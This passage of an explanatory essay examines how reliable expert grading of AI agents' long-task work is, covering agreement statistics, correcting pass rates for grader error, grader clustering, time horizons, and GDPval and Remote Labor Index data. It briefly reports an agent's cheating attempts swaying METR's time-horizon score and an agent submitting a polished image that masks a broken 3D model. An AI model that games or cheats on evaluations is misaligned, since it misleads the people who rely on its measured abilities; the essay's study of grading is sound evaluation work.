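# How reliable is holistic expert grading of AI agents' work on long tasks?

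## What holistic grading is and how its reliability is measured

Holistic grading means giving a whole piece of work one overall verdict, without a fixed formula that adds up separate marks. Teachers grade essays and panels of scientists review grant applications this way. Several organisations now use it to grade the work of AI agents, which are systems built on AI models that carry out a task by themselves over many steps, opening files, running programs and checking the results. When the task would take a professional days, often nobody can specify in advance exactly what a good result looks like, so an expert has to judge the result.

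One such task appears in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 post. A client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut (roughly rectangular) stone and wants to see it with a marquise cut, which is long and pointed at both ends. The client supplies a photo and a table of specifications, and asks for a 3D model and photorealistic renders in rose gold and yellow gold. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier AI models had. On closer examination, the Center for AI Safety still found it unprofessional because the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, had a rounded, low-effort design.

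A test script could confirm that the 3D file opens, that the stone has the right proportions, and that the folder contains two images in two colours of gold. It could probably also count the prongs. But it could not determine whether a jeweller would be willing to present the images as their own work, and two jewellers might disagree about that.

If graders disagree, part of the agent's score depends on who did the grading. How large is that part, and which grading procedures reduce it?

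### Long tasks and three ways to score them

The ring comes from one of 240 freelance projects that Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought or licensed from the people who had done the work. The projects took those people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Such tasks are called long-horizon tasks because they take a skilled person hours, days or weeks, and the agent carries them out in many steps.

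Definitions of a long task vary. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that do long tasks, measures length by the number of sequential decisions a task requires, regardless of who attempts it. But an observer sees only the steps an agent took, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-step task into eighty steps. Measuring length by the time a human would need to do the task avoids this problem, and also roughly indicates how much a grader has to check.

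The deliverable is what the agent hands over at the end, such as a report, a set of files or a change to a program's code. There are three main ways to score it.

Algorithmic scoring uses code to grade an agent's work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared scoring methods in August 2025, and its *Research Update* gives SWE-Bench Verified as the standard example of this one. The benchmark runs an agent's code against tests that human programmers wrote for their own solution to the same problem. These tests are fast, cost little and can be reused for new models. They are of little use for work such as documentation, because it is hard to write a test for whether prose explains a program well.

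In rubric grading, someone lists criteria in advance, a grader marks each one separately, and a rule combines the marks. In educational testing, this is called analytic scoring (*Assessment Glossary*, National Council on Measurement in Education). *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web-browsing tasks, has 3 to 12 criteria per task, which a machine judge (an AI model acting as grader) marks. It reports two scores: the average over the criteria, and a strict score that counts a task only if the agent met every criterion. The choice of rule matters a good deal, because an agent that meets five of six criteria gets 83% under the first and 0% under the second.

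Holistic grading has no such rule. It can still have criteria, and the NCME definition requires them, but the grader decides how much each one weighs in the case at hand. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project and found them inadequate, especially in design work, where a deliverable could satisfy the listed items and still fall below professional standards. They instead asked whether a reasonable client would accept the deliverable as the commissioned work. This kind of yes-or-no verdict is an acceptability judgement.

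Their graders also see a reference deliverable, the professional's own version of the project, and choose one of three options:

- the agent's work falls short of the reference, so that a reasonable client would not accept it;
- it satisfies the brief as well as the reference does, and the client would accept it;
- the client would accept it, and its overall quality is higher than the reference's.

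The second and third options count as success. The scale combines whether a client would accept the work with how it compares to the professional's, and these judgments can differ. A client might well accept a ring that is slightly worse than the professional's, but a grader who thinks so has no obvious option to choose.

Some methods fall between rubrics and holistic grading. METR describes its manual review of code as holistic, but its reviewers marked five kinds of failure separately and passed a submission only if they found none. This is close to an all-or-nothing rubric, except that one of the five kinds covered any other quality problem that would stop a project from accepting the code.

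The verdicts described so far are absolute. The grader decides whether one deliverable is good enough, and the reference deliverable helps to show the standard required. In a side-by-side comparison, the grader sees the work of two agents and says which is better. Mazeika and colleagues collect both kinds of judgement and convert the comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one of winning a comparison. Comparisons pick up progress that absolute verdicts miss, because they distinguish a poor ring from a dreadful one when both would be judged unacceptable, but even the better ring may be one that no client would pay for.

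### Reliability, validity and noise

The NCME glossary defines reliability as the degree to which scores stay consistent when the same measurement procedure is repeated. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of the scores for a given use. A procedure can produce consistent scores even when evidence and theory don't support the way those scores are interpreted.

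A test script normally gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, but whether its score is valid depends on how the score is interpreted. METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed every test, and judged that none could go into the project as it stood. They estimated that those four needed roughly 26 more minutes of human work on average. The sample is small, and both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and formatting. Still, the 38% looks like a fair measure of how often the agent got the core function right, but a poor measure of how often it produced usable code.

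Human graders can agree and be wrong too. Another client in the Center for AI Safety's post wanted a redesigned bathroom, with photorealistic renders. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture made with an image generator and an untextured, misshapen 3D model. Suppose three graders look only at the picture and all accept the work. Their agreement is perfect, but the client has a picture of a bathroom that matches no design. As Caban (2026) writes in *Measurement Without Validity*, "agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." Adding a fourth grader who also ignored the 3D file would not help.

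Errors in grading are bias when graders share them and noise when they vary with the grader or the day. *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, distinguishes three sources of noise and illustrates them with two judges who each sentence the same ten offenders. The example applies easily to grading.

Level noise is a difference in overall severity. Two graders look at the same 50 deliverables; one accepts ten and the other accepts four.

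Pattern noise is a difference in how graders react to particular items. A jeweller and a 3D artist may be equally strict on average, but the jeweller rejects a ring for its prongs and forgives the flat lighting in the renders, while the artist does the reverse. If each ranked the same ten rings, their rankings would differ.

Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same thing at different times. A grader might reject the ring late on a Friday but accept it on a Monday morning. *How noisy is your company*, a strategy+business review of the book, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

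According to Sibony and Sunstein, pattern noise is in many cases the largest kind of noise, although people think of level noise first. Pattern noise is also harder to see. If each grader gives only one verdict on each deliverable, nobody can tell pattern noise from occasion noise, because a grader who rejected the work might have accepted it a week later. Separating the two requires the same person to grade the same work twice, without remembering the first verdict.

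Judgments in other fields contain a lot of noise. In one study of criminal sentencing that Sibony and Sunstein describe, the average sentence was seven years, and the difference between two randomly chosen judges was 3.5 years. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a typical performance rating at work relates to the employee's actual performance. Sentencing a person and accepting a 3D model are very different jobs, so these figures are weak evidence of how noisy the grading of AI agents is, but they are a reason to measure it.

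### Raw agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict:

raw agreement = (number both accept + number both reject) / total number

Its weakness is that graders can agree by luck, and they will do so very often when nearly all the work gets the same verdict. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

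kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. It equals the product of their acceptance rates plus the product of their rejection rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and negative values mean less.

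Take 100 invented deliverables from an agent that is not yet very good. Two graders judge all of them.

| | Grader B accepts | Grader B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A accepts | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Grader A rejects | 3 | 93 | 96 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Raw agreement is (1 + 93) / 100, or 94%. Chance agreement is 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96, or about 0.923, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.22. The experts agreed on 94 of the 100 deliverables, only slightly more than the 92 or so expected if each had rejected 96 at random.

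Both graders also report a pass rate of 4%, so the table contains no level noise. They disagree about which deliverables to accept. Of the seven deliverables that at least one grader accepted, both accepted only one.

Now suppose the agent improves, and the graders both accept 47 deliverables, both reject 47, and still disagree on six. Raw agreement is still 94%, but chance agreement falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.88.

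The same thing happens with real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, used records of two veterinary eye specialists who examined 60 dogs and judged whether each dog's left eye was sound enough for breeding. The specialists agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but both said yes for 52 of those and no for only one. Kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the agreements between yes and no by hand, without changing the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

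Statisticians call this the kappa paradox and disagree about what it implies. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, consider kappa so sensitive to the mix of cases that its values can be compared between studies only in broad terms. Some researchers prefer an adjusted version, equal to twice the raw agreement minus one, which ignores the mix and gives 0.88 for both of the invented tables.

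That adjustment hides too much for acceptability judgements, because the main result of such an evaluation is the number of acceptances, and the first pair of graders mostly disagree about what to accept. A better remedy, which Kowalska and colleagues also describe, is to report agreement separately for each verdict. Agreement on acceptances is twice the number both graders accept, divided by that same figure plus the number of disagreements. In the first table this gives 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%, and the matching figure for rejections is 97%. A kappa based on few acceptances is also imprecise. For the dogs' left eyes, its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.02 to 0.38.

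Kappa suits verdicts that fall into categories. For numerical scores, such as marks out of 100, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). In the basic model that Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out, each score is the sum of an overall average, the amount by which this deliverable truly differs from the average, and noise. Then:

ICC = variance between deliverables / (variance between deliverables + variance from noise)

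If the true quality of the deliverables has a standard deviation of 15 points and the grading noise has a standard deviation of 10, the ICC is 225 / (225 + 100), or 0.69. If the same graders, equally noisy, grade a batch of uniformly weak work whose true quality has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the ICC drops to 25 / (25 + 100), or 0.20. The ICC therefore also depends on how much the work varies in quality, and a low value can mean that the graders are erratic or that the deliverables are hard to tell apart.

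The ICC has several versions. An ICC for consistency ignores level noise, so it equals 1 if one grader always gives ten points fewer than another but they otherwise match. An ICC for absolute agreement would be lowered by that ten-point gap. Consistency is enough for ranking agents when the same graders score all of them, but a pass rate needs absolute agreement. An ICC can also describe either a single grader or the average of several, and it is normally higher for the average. Geijer and colleagues warn that readers can't understand a reported ICC unless they know which version was used.

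No value of either statistic is good enough for every purpose. Liljequist and colleagues note that researchers often regard an ICC above 0.8 or 0.9 as good or excellent, and that below 0.5 the noise is larger than the real differences, but they think the acceptable value should depend on the intended use. Many papers interpret kappa using a scale that calls anything above 0.61 "substantial". Caban objects that this scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation.

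A more basic problem is that many papers report no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 report none. He chose the papers for their prominence and relevance, so the share is not an estimate for the whole field. When a paper gives only raw agreement, readers cannot tell whether 94% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.88 or 0.22.

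## How grading errors change a benchmark score

Agreement statistics measure how much graders differ, but not how far a published pass rate is from the truth. That error depends on the false-rejection rate, which is how often graders reject acceptable work, and the false-acceptance rate, which is how often they accept unacceptable work.

When experts disagree, the meaning of "in fact" is unclear. It could mean the verdict most qualified graders would reach with unlimited time to examine the deliverable, or that real clients pay for the work. The algebra is the same under either definition, but the error rates may be quite different.

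### From the true pass rate to the recorded one

Let p be the share of an agent's deliverables that are truly acceptable. Let a be the chance that a grader accepts an acceptable deliverable (one minus the false-rejection rate), and b the chance that a grader accepts an unacceptable one (the false-acceptance rate). The recorded pass rate, q, includes both the acceptable and the unacceptable work that graders accept.

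q = pa + (1 − p)b

Suppose graders accept 70% of acceptable deliverables (a = 0.7) and 5% of unacceptable ones (b = 0.05). An agent submits 100 deliverables, of which 20 are acceptable. On average, the graders accept 14 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80, so the recorded pass rate is 18%. If a better agent submits 100 deliverables, of which 40 are acceptable, the graders accept an average of 28 of those and 3 of the other 60, so the recorded pass rate is 31%.

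Anyone who knows a and b can run the calculation backwards:

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

For the second agent this gives (0.31 − 0.05) / 0.65, or 40%. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation for medical tests. METR (2026) used the special case where b is zero in its study of code maintainers. It divided agents' pass rates by 0.68, the share of previously accepted human code that the maintainers accepted.

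Grading errors can raise or lower a benchmark score, depending on the true pass rate. Suppose graders pass 70% of good work (a = 0.7) and 5% of bad work (b = 0.05). The recorded pass rate then equals the true rate, p, when p = b / (1 − a + b), or about 14%. These graders overstate the pass rates of agents below that point and understate those of agents above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a machine judge that accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. That judge overstates every true pass rate below 75%.

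The correction fails if a equals b, because graders who accept good and bad work equally often produce the same pass rate for every agent. The recorded pass rate also limits which error rates are possible. If graders do better than chance, q can't be lower than b, so an evaluation that records a 4% pass rate over many tasks can't have a false-acceptance rate much above 4%. An analyst who assumes 6% will get a negative estimate of p. Edwards and colleagues suggest ruling out such values when nobody has measured the error rates and the analyst has to try a range of guesses.

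### Gaps between agents shrink

In the example, the true gap between the two agents is 20 percentage points and the recorded gap is 13. Subtracting one agent's formula from the other's shows why:

recorded gap = (a − b) × true gap

The factor here is 0.65 because the gap shrinks by the sum of the two error rates, 30% plus 5%. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* (Meyer and Mittag, 2014) describes the same result in economics, where errors in a yes-or-no outcome make the effect being studied look smaller.

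A smaller gap between two models' scores takes more tasks to detect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a sample-size formula in which the number of tasks needed is proportional to one over the square of the gap. These graders shrink the gap to 0.65 times its true size, so the comparison needs about 2.4 times as many tasks (1/0.65² ≈ 2.4).

That figure is a rule of thumb, because grading errors also change how much the scores vary. Suppose an evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap between the 20% agent and the 40% agent at the usual 5% significance level. If the agents attempt different tasks, each needs about 80 tasks with perfect graders and about 170 with these graders, which is 2.1 times as many.

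If both agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task. Miller recommends this because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and taking differences removes much of that shared variation. But grading errors make the agents' graded results less correlated, so less of the variation cancels. If the agents' true results have a correlation of 0.5 and graders make their mistakes independently, the number of tasks needed rises from about 40 to about 130, or 3.2 times as many. Task-by-task comparison is still the better design, but noisy grading reduces its precision more than it does when the agents attempt different tasks.

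The Rogan-Gladen correction turns a 13-point gap back into 20 points by dividing it by 0.65, but it also divides the standard error by 0.65, so the gap is no easier to tell from zero.

### When nearly all the work is unacceptable

METR (2026) says in a January post on the limitations of time horizons that it and most other benchmark developers mainly create tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Pass rates on a new benchmark are therefore often very low, so even a careful grader's false acceptances can make up a large share of the recorded passes.

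Suppose 2% of an agent's deliverables are acceptable, and graders accept 90% of acceptable work and 3% of unacceptable work. Of 1,000 deliverables, 20 are acceptable, and the graders accept 18 of them. They also accept about 29 of the other 980. The recorded pass rate is 4.7%, more than double the true rate, and 62% of the recorded passes are false.

Grading errors also make progress look slower. If a new version of the agent doubles its true rate from 2% to 4%, the recorded rate rises by just over a third, from 4.7% to 6.5%.

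A low rate is hard to correct for measurement errors. Edwards and colleagues estimate how common HIV was among pregnant participants in an East African survey. A rapid test came back positive for 12 of 225 people, or 5.3%. A separate validation study suggested that the test detects 94.1% of infections and gives a negative result for 96.9% of people without HIV. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the corrected figure is compatible with both zero and 9%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the validation study, which included only 32 people without HIV. The test wrongly flagged one of them, and if it had flagged none, the corrected estimate would have been nearly 6%.

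The equivalent for an agent benchmark is a set of deliverables known to be unacceptable. In the example with a 2% true rate, graders would have to mark about 370 of these, mixed in with the rest, to reduce the standard error from uncertainty about b to one percentage point. Known-good controls, meaning work already accepted in practice, would barely help, because they measure a, and at a 2% pass rate almost all of the error comes from b. Having a second grader re-check the 47 acceptances would probably take less work, provided the second grader doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

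### Which errors average out

When graders give marks out of 100, random mistakes often roughly cancel over enough tasks, because a grader may give one report five points too many and the next five too few. With accept-or-reject verdicts, a grader can only be too generous to unacceptable work and too harsh to acceptable work, so mistakes cancel only if the two kinds happen to be equally common. If graders accept 70% of acceptable work and 5% of unacceptable work, an agent whose work is acceptable on 40% of tasks will score close to 31% on a thousand tasks and closer still on ten thousand.

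Random variation around the 31% does average out over tasks. It comes from things such as whether the benchmark happened to include easy projects, whether the agent had a good run, and whether a grader was generous about one borderline deliverable. The ordinary standard error of a pass rate, √(q(1 − q)/n) for n tasks, already covers this variation if the verdicts are independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for adding error bars to evaluations, says that many evaluations don't report even that. Lee and colleagues point out that the standard methods for calculating error bars assume the scores themselves are right.

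Differences between graders average out as more graders are added, but not as the same graders grade more tasks. If four people grade 200 deliverables, 50 each, and one of them is unusually strict, all 50 of that person's verdicts are too harsh.

Survey researchers have the same problem with interviewers, and they measure it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of deliverables each grader marks, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variance in verdicts that comes from who did the grading. ρ is an intraclass correlation calculated with verdicts grouped by grader rather than by deliverable, so a high value is bad here.

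If n verdicts are independent, the variance of the pass rate is v/n, where v is the variance of a single verdict. If each grader gives m verdicts and any two of them have a covariance of ρv, each verdict shares that covariance with m − 1 others, so the variance of the pass rate becomes (v/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If four graders split 200 tasks evenly and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The pass rate is then only as precise as one from 200 / 3.45, or about 58, independently graded tasks. If the recorded rate is 30%, the ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 36%, and the interval adjusted for the design effect runs from about 18% to 42%.

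At a 30% pass rate, even a ρ of 0.05 means that graders' underlying acceptance rates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so one grader might accept 20% of the work and another 40%.

| Tasks | Graders | Deliverables per grader | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 50 | 3.45 | 58 |
| 400 | 4 | 100 | 5.95 | 67 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 50.95 | 79 |
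| 200 | 8 | 25 | 2.20 | 91 |

With four graders and a ρ of 0.05, the effective number of independent tasks cannot exceed 80 (4 divided by 0.05), however many tasks are graded. Doubling the number of graders helps more than multiplying the number of tasks by twenty.

The value of 0.05 is an assumption. *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting* gives a range for ρ of 1% to 12% in face-to-face surveys, with most values below 2%. With four graders, 200 tasks would be equivalent to 134 independent tasks at 1% and 29 at 12%. *Interviewer effects on underreporting of traditional contraceptive use* reports a far higher value in an Indian survey, attributing about 29% of the variation in one set of answers to the interviewer. I would not expect graders to differ less than interviewers, because graders make the judgement themselves, while interviewers mostly record what somebody else tells them.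 Surveys can't show whether this is true, though.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator assigns work to graders at random. If the jeweller grades all the rings and the architect grades all the bathrooms, nobody can tell whether low scores on the rings are due to a strict jeweller or hard projects.

Miller recommends a closely related adjustment for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about the same passage of text. On one reading benchmark, the standard error tripled once he allowed for the grouping. The same method works when each grader's scores form a group, although four graders are too few to estimate well how much graders vary.

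A mistake that all graders share, such as ignoring the 3D file in the bathroom project, doesn't average out over tasks or graders.

### Comparing two agents

Suppose two agents are equally good, with 30% of their work acceptable. A lenient panel grades the first agent, passing 80% of acceptable work (a = 0.8) and 10% of unacceptable work (b = 0.10). A strict panel grades the second, passing 60% of acceptable work (a = 0.6) and 2% of unacceptable work (b = 0.02). The recorded pass rates are 31% and 19%, a 12-point gap due entirely to the graders. This can easily happen when an organisation tests a new model months after the old one and hires new graders.

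If one panel grades both agents, and each grader marks an equal share of each agent's work, the false gap disappears because severity affects both agents alike. Two equally good agents get the same expected score as each other, whether the panel is strict or lenient. A real gap still shrinks by the factor a − b. The same graders may become stricter over time, so it is safer to mix both agents' work in one queue than to grade the second agent a year later.

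Using the same graders for every agent doesn't make scores comparable when the graders' error rates depend on the agent. For example, two agents might each produce acceptable work 20% of the time, and the graders might accept 70% of that work from each. If the graders also wrongly accept 5% of the first agent's bad work but 15% of the second's, because the second's looks more polished, the first agent scores 18% and the second 26%.

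*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a machine judge's errors reversed the ranking of two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology exam questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3, where a − b was 0.09, than for Qwen 2.5, where it was 0.38.

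The Rogan-Gladen correction made the estimated gap between the two models less accurate when Fiedler used a single pair of error rates for both. The estimate became −33 points, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval was then −64 to +53 points. A different method starts from a sample of each model's answers with known labels and uses the judge only to refine the estimate. It got the direction of the gap right, although its estimate was about 15 points.

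Expert graders should be able to do better than an a − b of 0.09. But Fiedler knew that the judge had got the order wrong only because he had an answer key. An evaluator who asks whether a client would accept a ring usually has no such key, and so couldn't tell a reversed ranking from a correct one.

The correction therefore needs error rates measured on each agent's own work, or at least a check that the rates are similar across agents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from peer reviews made similar points. The paper estimated the model's error rates from 164 pairs with known labels, on which the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. It then used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, and lists as a limitation the assumption that the rates hold for all of those pairs.

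### Time horizons

A time horizon turns pass rates on tasks of different lengths into a single figure, the length of task (in human working time) at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. In the version that METR (2026) sets out in a post on modelling assumptions, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

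1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For very short tasks the curve approaches 100%, and for very long ones it approaches zero.

Graders who make mistakes change both ends. Putting the curve into the formula for q gives a recorded pass rate of

b + (a − b) / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This can't rise above a, even for trivial tasks, or fall below b. Setting it equal to one half and solving for t gives the task length at which the recorded pass rate crosses 50%:

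recorded horizon = h × ((a − 0.5) / (0.5 − b))^(1/β)

With a at 0.7 and b at 0.05, the expression in the outer brackets is 0.44. If β is 1, a true horizon of 10 hours is measured as 4.4 hours. If β is 0.6, roughly the slope implied by METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, the same horizon is measured as 2.6 hours. When the curve is flatter, the same grading errors move its 50% crossing point further.

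If graders reject half of all acceptable work, the recorded pass rate never rises above 50% and no agent has a measurable 50% horizon. Stricter horizons become unmeasurable at lower error rates. An 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of five, can't be measured when graders accept only 70% of good work. METR's January post notes that if faulty tasks or labels cap a benchmark at 98%, every model's 99% horizon will come out as zero. The 2025 paper notes that horizons at very high success rates need labels with almost no noise. Such labels are hard to get for realistic difficult tasks, which often need manual grading, as the paper also notes.

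False acceptances lengthen the recorded horizon, which grows without limit as their rate, b, approaches one half. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts at cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

In practice, evaluators estimate the horizon by fitting the original curve, which has no cap, to the recorded results. Because that curve must approach 100% on easy tasks, it can only fit rejections there by becoming flatter. For example, the agent with a true horizon of 10 hours and a β of 1 might be tested on a very large set of tasks whose lengths are evenly distributed, on a logarithmic scale, between one minute and 30 hours. The fitted curve then gives a 50% horizon of about 2.7 hours, lower than the 4.4 hours at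 which the recorded pass rate crosses 50%. The 80% horizon falls from 2.5 hours to less than a minute.

A small number of failures on easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. METR refitted its curve for Claude Opus 4.6 after changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. Without the easy failures, the curve was steeper and fell below 50% at a shorter task length. METR's data can't show whether any of those failures were grading errors, but a false rejection would affect the fit in the same way.

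One remedy is to include the cap and the floor in the curve. Researchers who study perception have long done this, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when a light is obvious. *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry* fits the same capped curve to whether people report seeing a flash, and allows a miss rate of up to 1% at high brightness and a false-report rate of up to 5%. METR tried a cap of 99.5%. If graders reject 30% of good work, the cap has to be far lower. It is better to measure the cap directly than to estimate it from the fit, because a benchmark of only long tasks has few results near the top of the curve, so a strict grader and a weak agent can produce nearly the same data.

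Grading errors could also mislead people who study the shape of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord first proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time, and later concluded that the chance falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a mixture of easier and harder tasks would produce the same pattern even if the chance of failure stayed constant within each task. False rejections would also produce it, because they add failures on the shortest tasks, where a capable agent should have almost none, which makes the risk look high at the start and lower afterwards.

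This assumes that a, the share of good work that graders accept, is the same for every task, which is probably too simple. A deliverable that took forty hours gives graders more to object to than one that took ten minutes. Suppose graders accept 95% of good work on ten-minute tasks and only 50% on forty-hour tasks. An agent that never made a mistake would then have a recorded time horizon of forty hours.

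## Agreement between experts in evaluations of agents

Most of the error rates in the previous section were assumptions, because few evaluations of agents include deliverables of known quality. Some evaluations do publish how often their graders agree with each other, which is indirect evidence of how often the graders make mistakes.

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, reports 71% agreement between its graders, and the Remote Labor Index reports 94%. The Remote Labor Index graders rejected nearly all the work, so they would often have agreed by chance alone. Correcting for this removes most of the difference, and the corrected agreement (kappa) is probably below 0.5 for both benchmarks.

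### Blind comparisons in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average, and each comes with the professional's own deliverable. OpenAI published 220 of them. For these, experts in the same occupation received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, which they ranked from best to worst.

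Graders took over an hour on average to make each comparison. A grader's first comparison on a particular task took 109 minutes, about 27% of the time a professional needed to do the work. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of nearly 2,000 comparisons per model.

A grader's verdict becomes a score, H, which is 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same deliverable:

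agreement = mean of 1 − |H1 − H2|

Agreement between two graders counts as 1 if they give the same verdict, 0 if they have opposite preferences, and 0.5 if one calls a tie and the other has a preference. Average agreement was 70.8%.

Patwardhan and colleagues do not report kappa because, they say, it is less directly applicable to ordinal scores (scores whose categories have an order). This is a fair objection to basic kappa, which treats a win and a tie as being as far apart as a win and a loss. But statisticians also use a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. For three evenly spaced scores, its standard linear weights are exactly 1 − |H1 − H2|, so the only thing missing is the agreement expected by chance.

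If graders record wins, ties and losses for the model in the proportions w, t and l, and assign them at random, then:

chance agreement = 1 − 2wl − t(1 − t)

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. If the split were roughly like that, with 40% wins, 10% ties and 50% losses, chance agreement would be 51%. The observed agreement of 70.8% would then give a weighted kappa of (0.708 − 0.51) / 0.49, or 0.40. But the 70.8% is an average over several models, most of them weaker. With 25% wins, 10% ties and 65% losses, chance agreement rises to about 59% and kappa falls to 0.30.

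Graders agreed more often about weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues say this is because weak work is easier to tell apart from a professional's and less likely to be preferred. But some of the increase would occur by chance, because most comparisons involving a weak model have the same outcome. GPT-4o had a win rate of only 12.5%. If another 5% of its comparisons were ties, graders choosing at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time.

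A simple model gives a rough estimate of how often graders err if they agree 70.8% of the time. Suppose there are no ties, one deliverable in each pair is truly better, and each grader independently picks it with probability c. Two graders then agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², which equals 0.708 when c is about 0.82. In the notation of the previous section, a is 0.82 and b is 0.18, so gaps between models shrink to about 65% of their true size. A model whose work is truly better on 20% of tasks would get a win rate of about 31%.

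This error rate can't be right for every model, because graders who made mistakes this often would give an 18% win rate even to a model that never deserved to win, and GPT-4o got less than that. Graders probably make fewer mistakes than this about weak models and more about strong ones, which are usually the models people most want to compare.

Graders also care about different things. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude Opus 4.1 lost most often because it did not fully follow the instructions. Claude did best on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so a grader who looks first at the slides could prefer Claude, while one who starts by recalculating the spreadsheet could prefer GPT-5, even if neither grader is stricter overall. Such disagreement is called pattern noise, and it makes the ranking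 of the two models depend partly on which kind of grader is more common.

The grading was not perfectly blind. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but left style and content alone, so graders may have recognised some of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Recognition could raise agreement above what the quality of the work justifies if both graders distrust AI, or lower it if one is sceptical of AI and the other enthusiastic.

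OpenAI also asked other experts to re-rate work by GPT-5 that the original grader had judged worse than the professional's. In 23% of these new ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's work. This figure may be too low, because the experts knew the first verdict from the wording of their options, which described preferring GPT-5's work as disagreeing with the original grader.

Only about 29% of the new ratings called the losing work bad or catastrophic. Close to half called it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. GPT-5's win rate was 39%. Even if it lost all its other comparisons, only about 18% of its work (29% of 61%) would have been unusable, assuming that the winning work was usable. The same deliverables could thus score 39% if graded on whether they beat a professional's work and about 82% if graded on whether they were usable, a much larger difference than changing the graders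 would make.

### Accept-or-reject verdicts in the Remote Labor Index

Grading is much quicker in the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues asked graders to take at most 20 minutes to decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The graders took 11.4 minutes on average, less than 1% of the average of 28.9 hours that professionals had taken to do the projects. The graders were a mix of trained workers and subject experts, and they knew which deliverable came from the AI.

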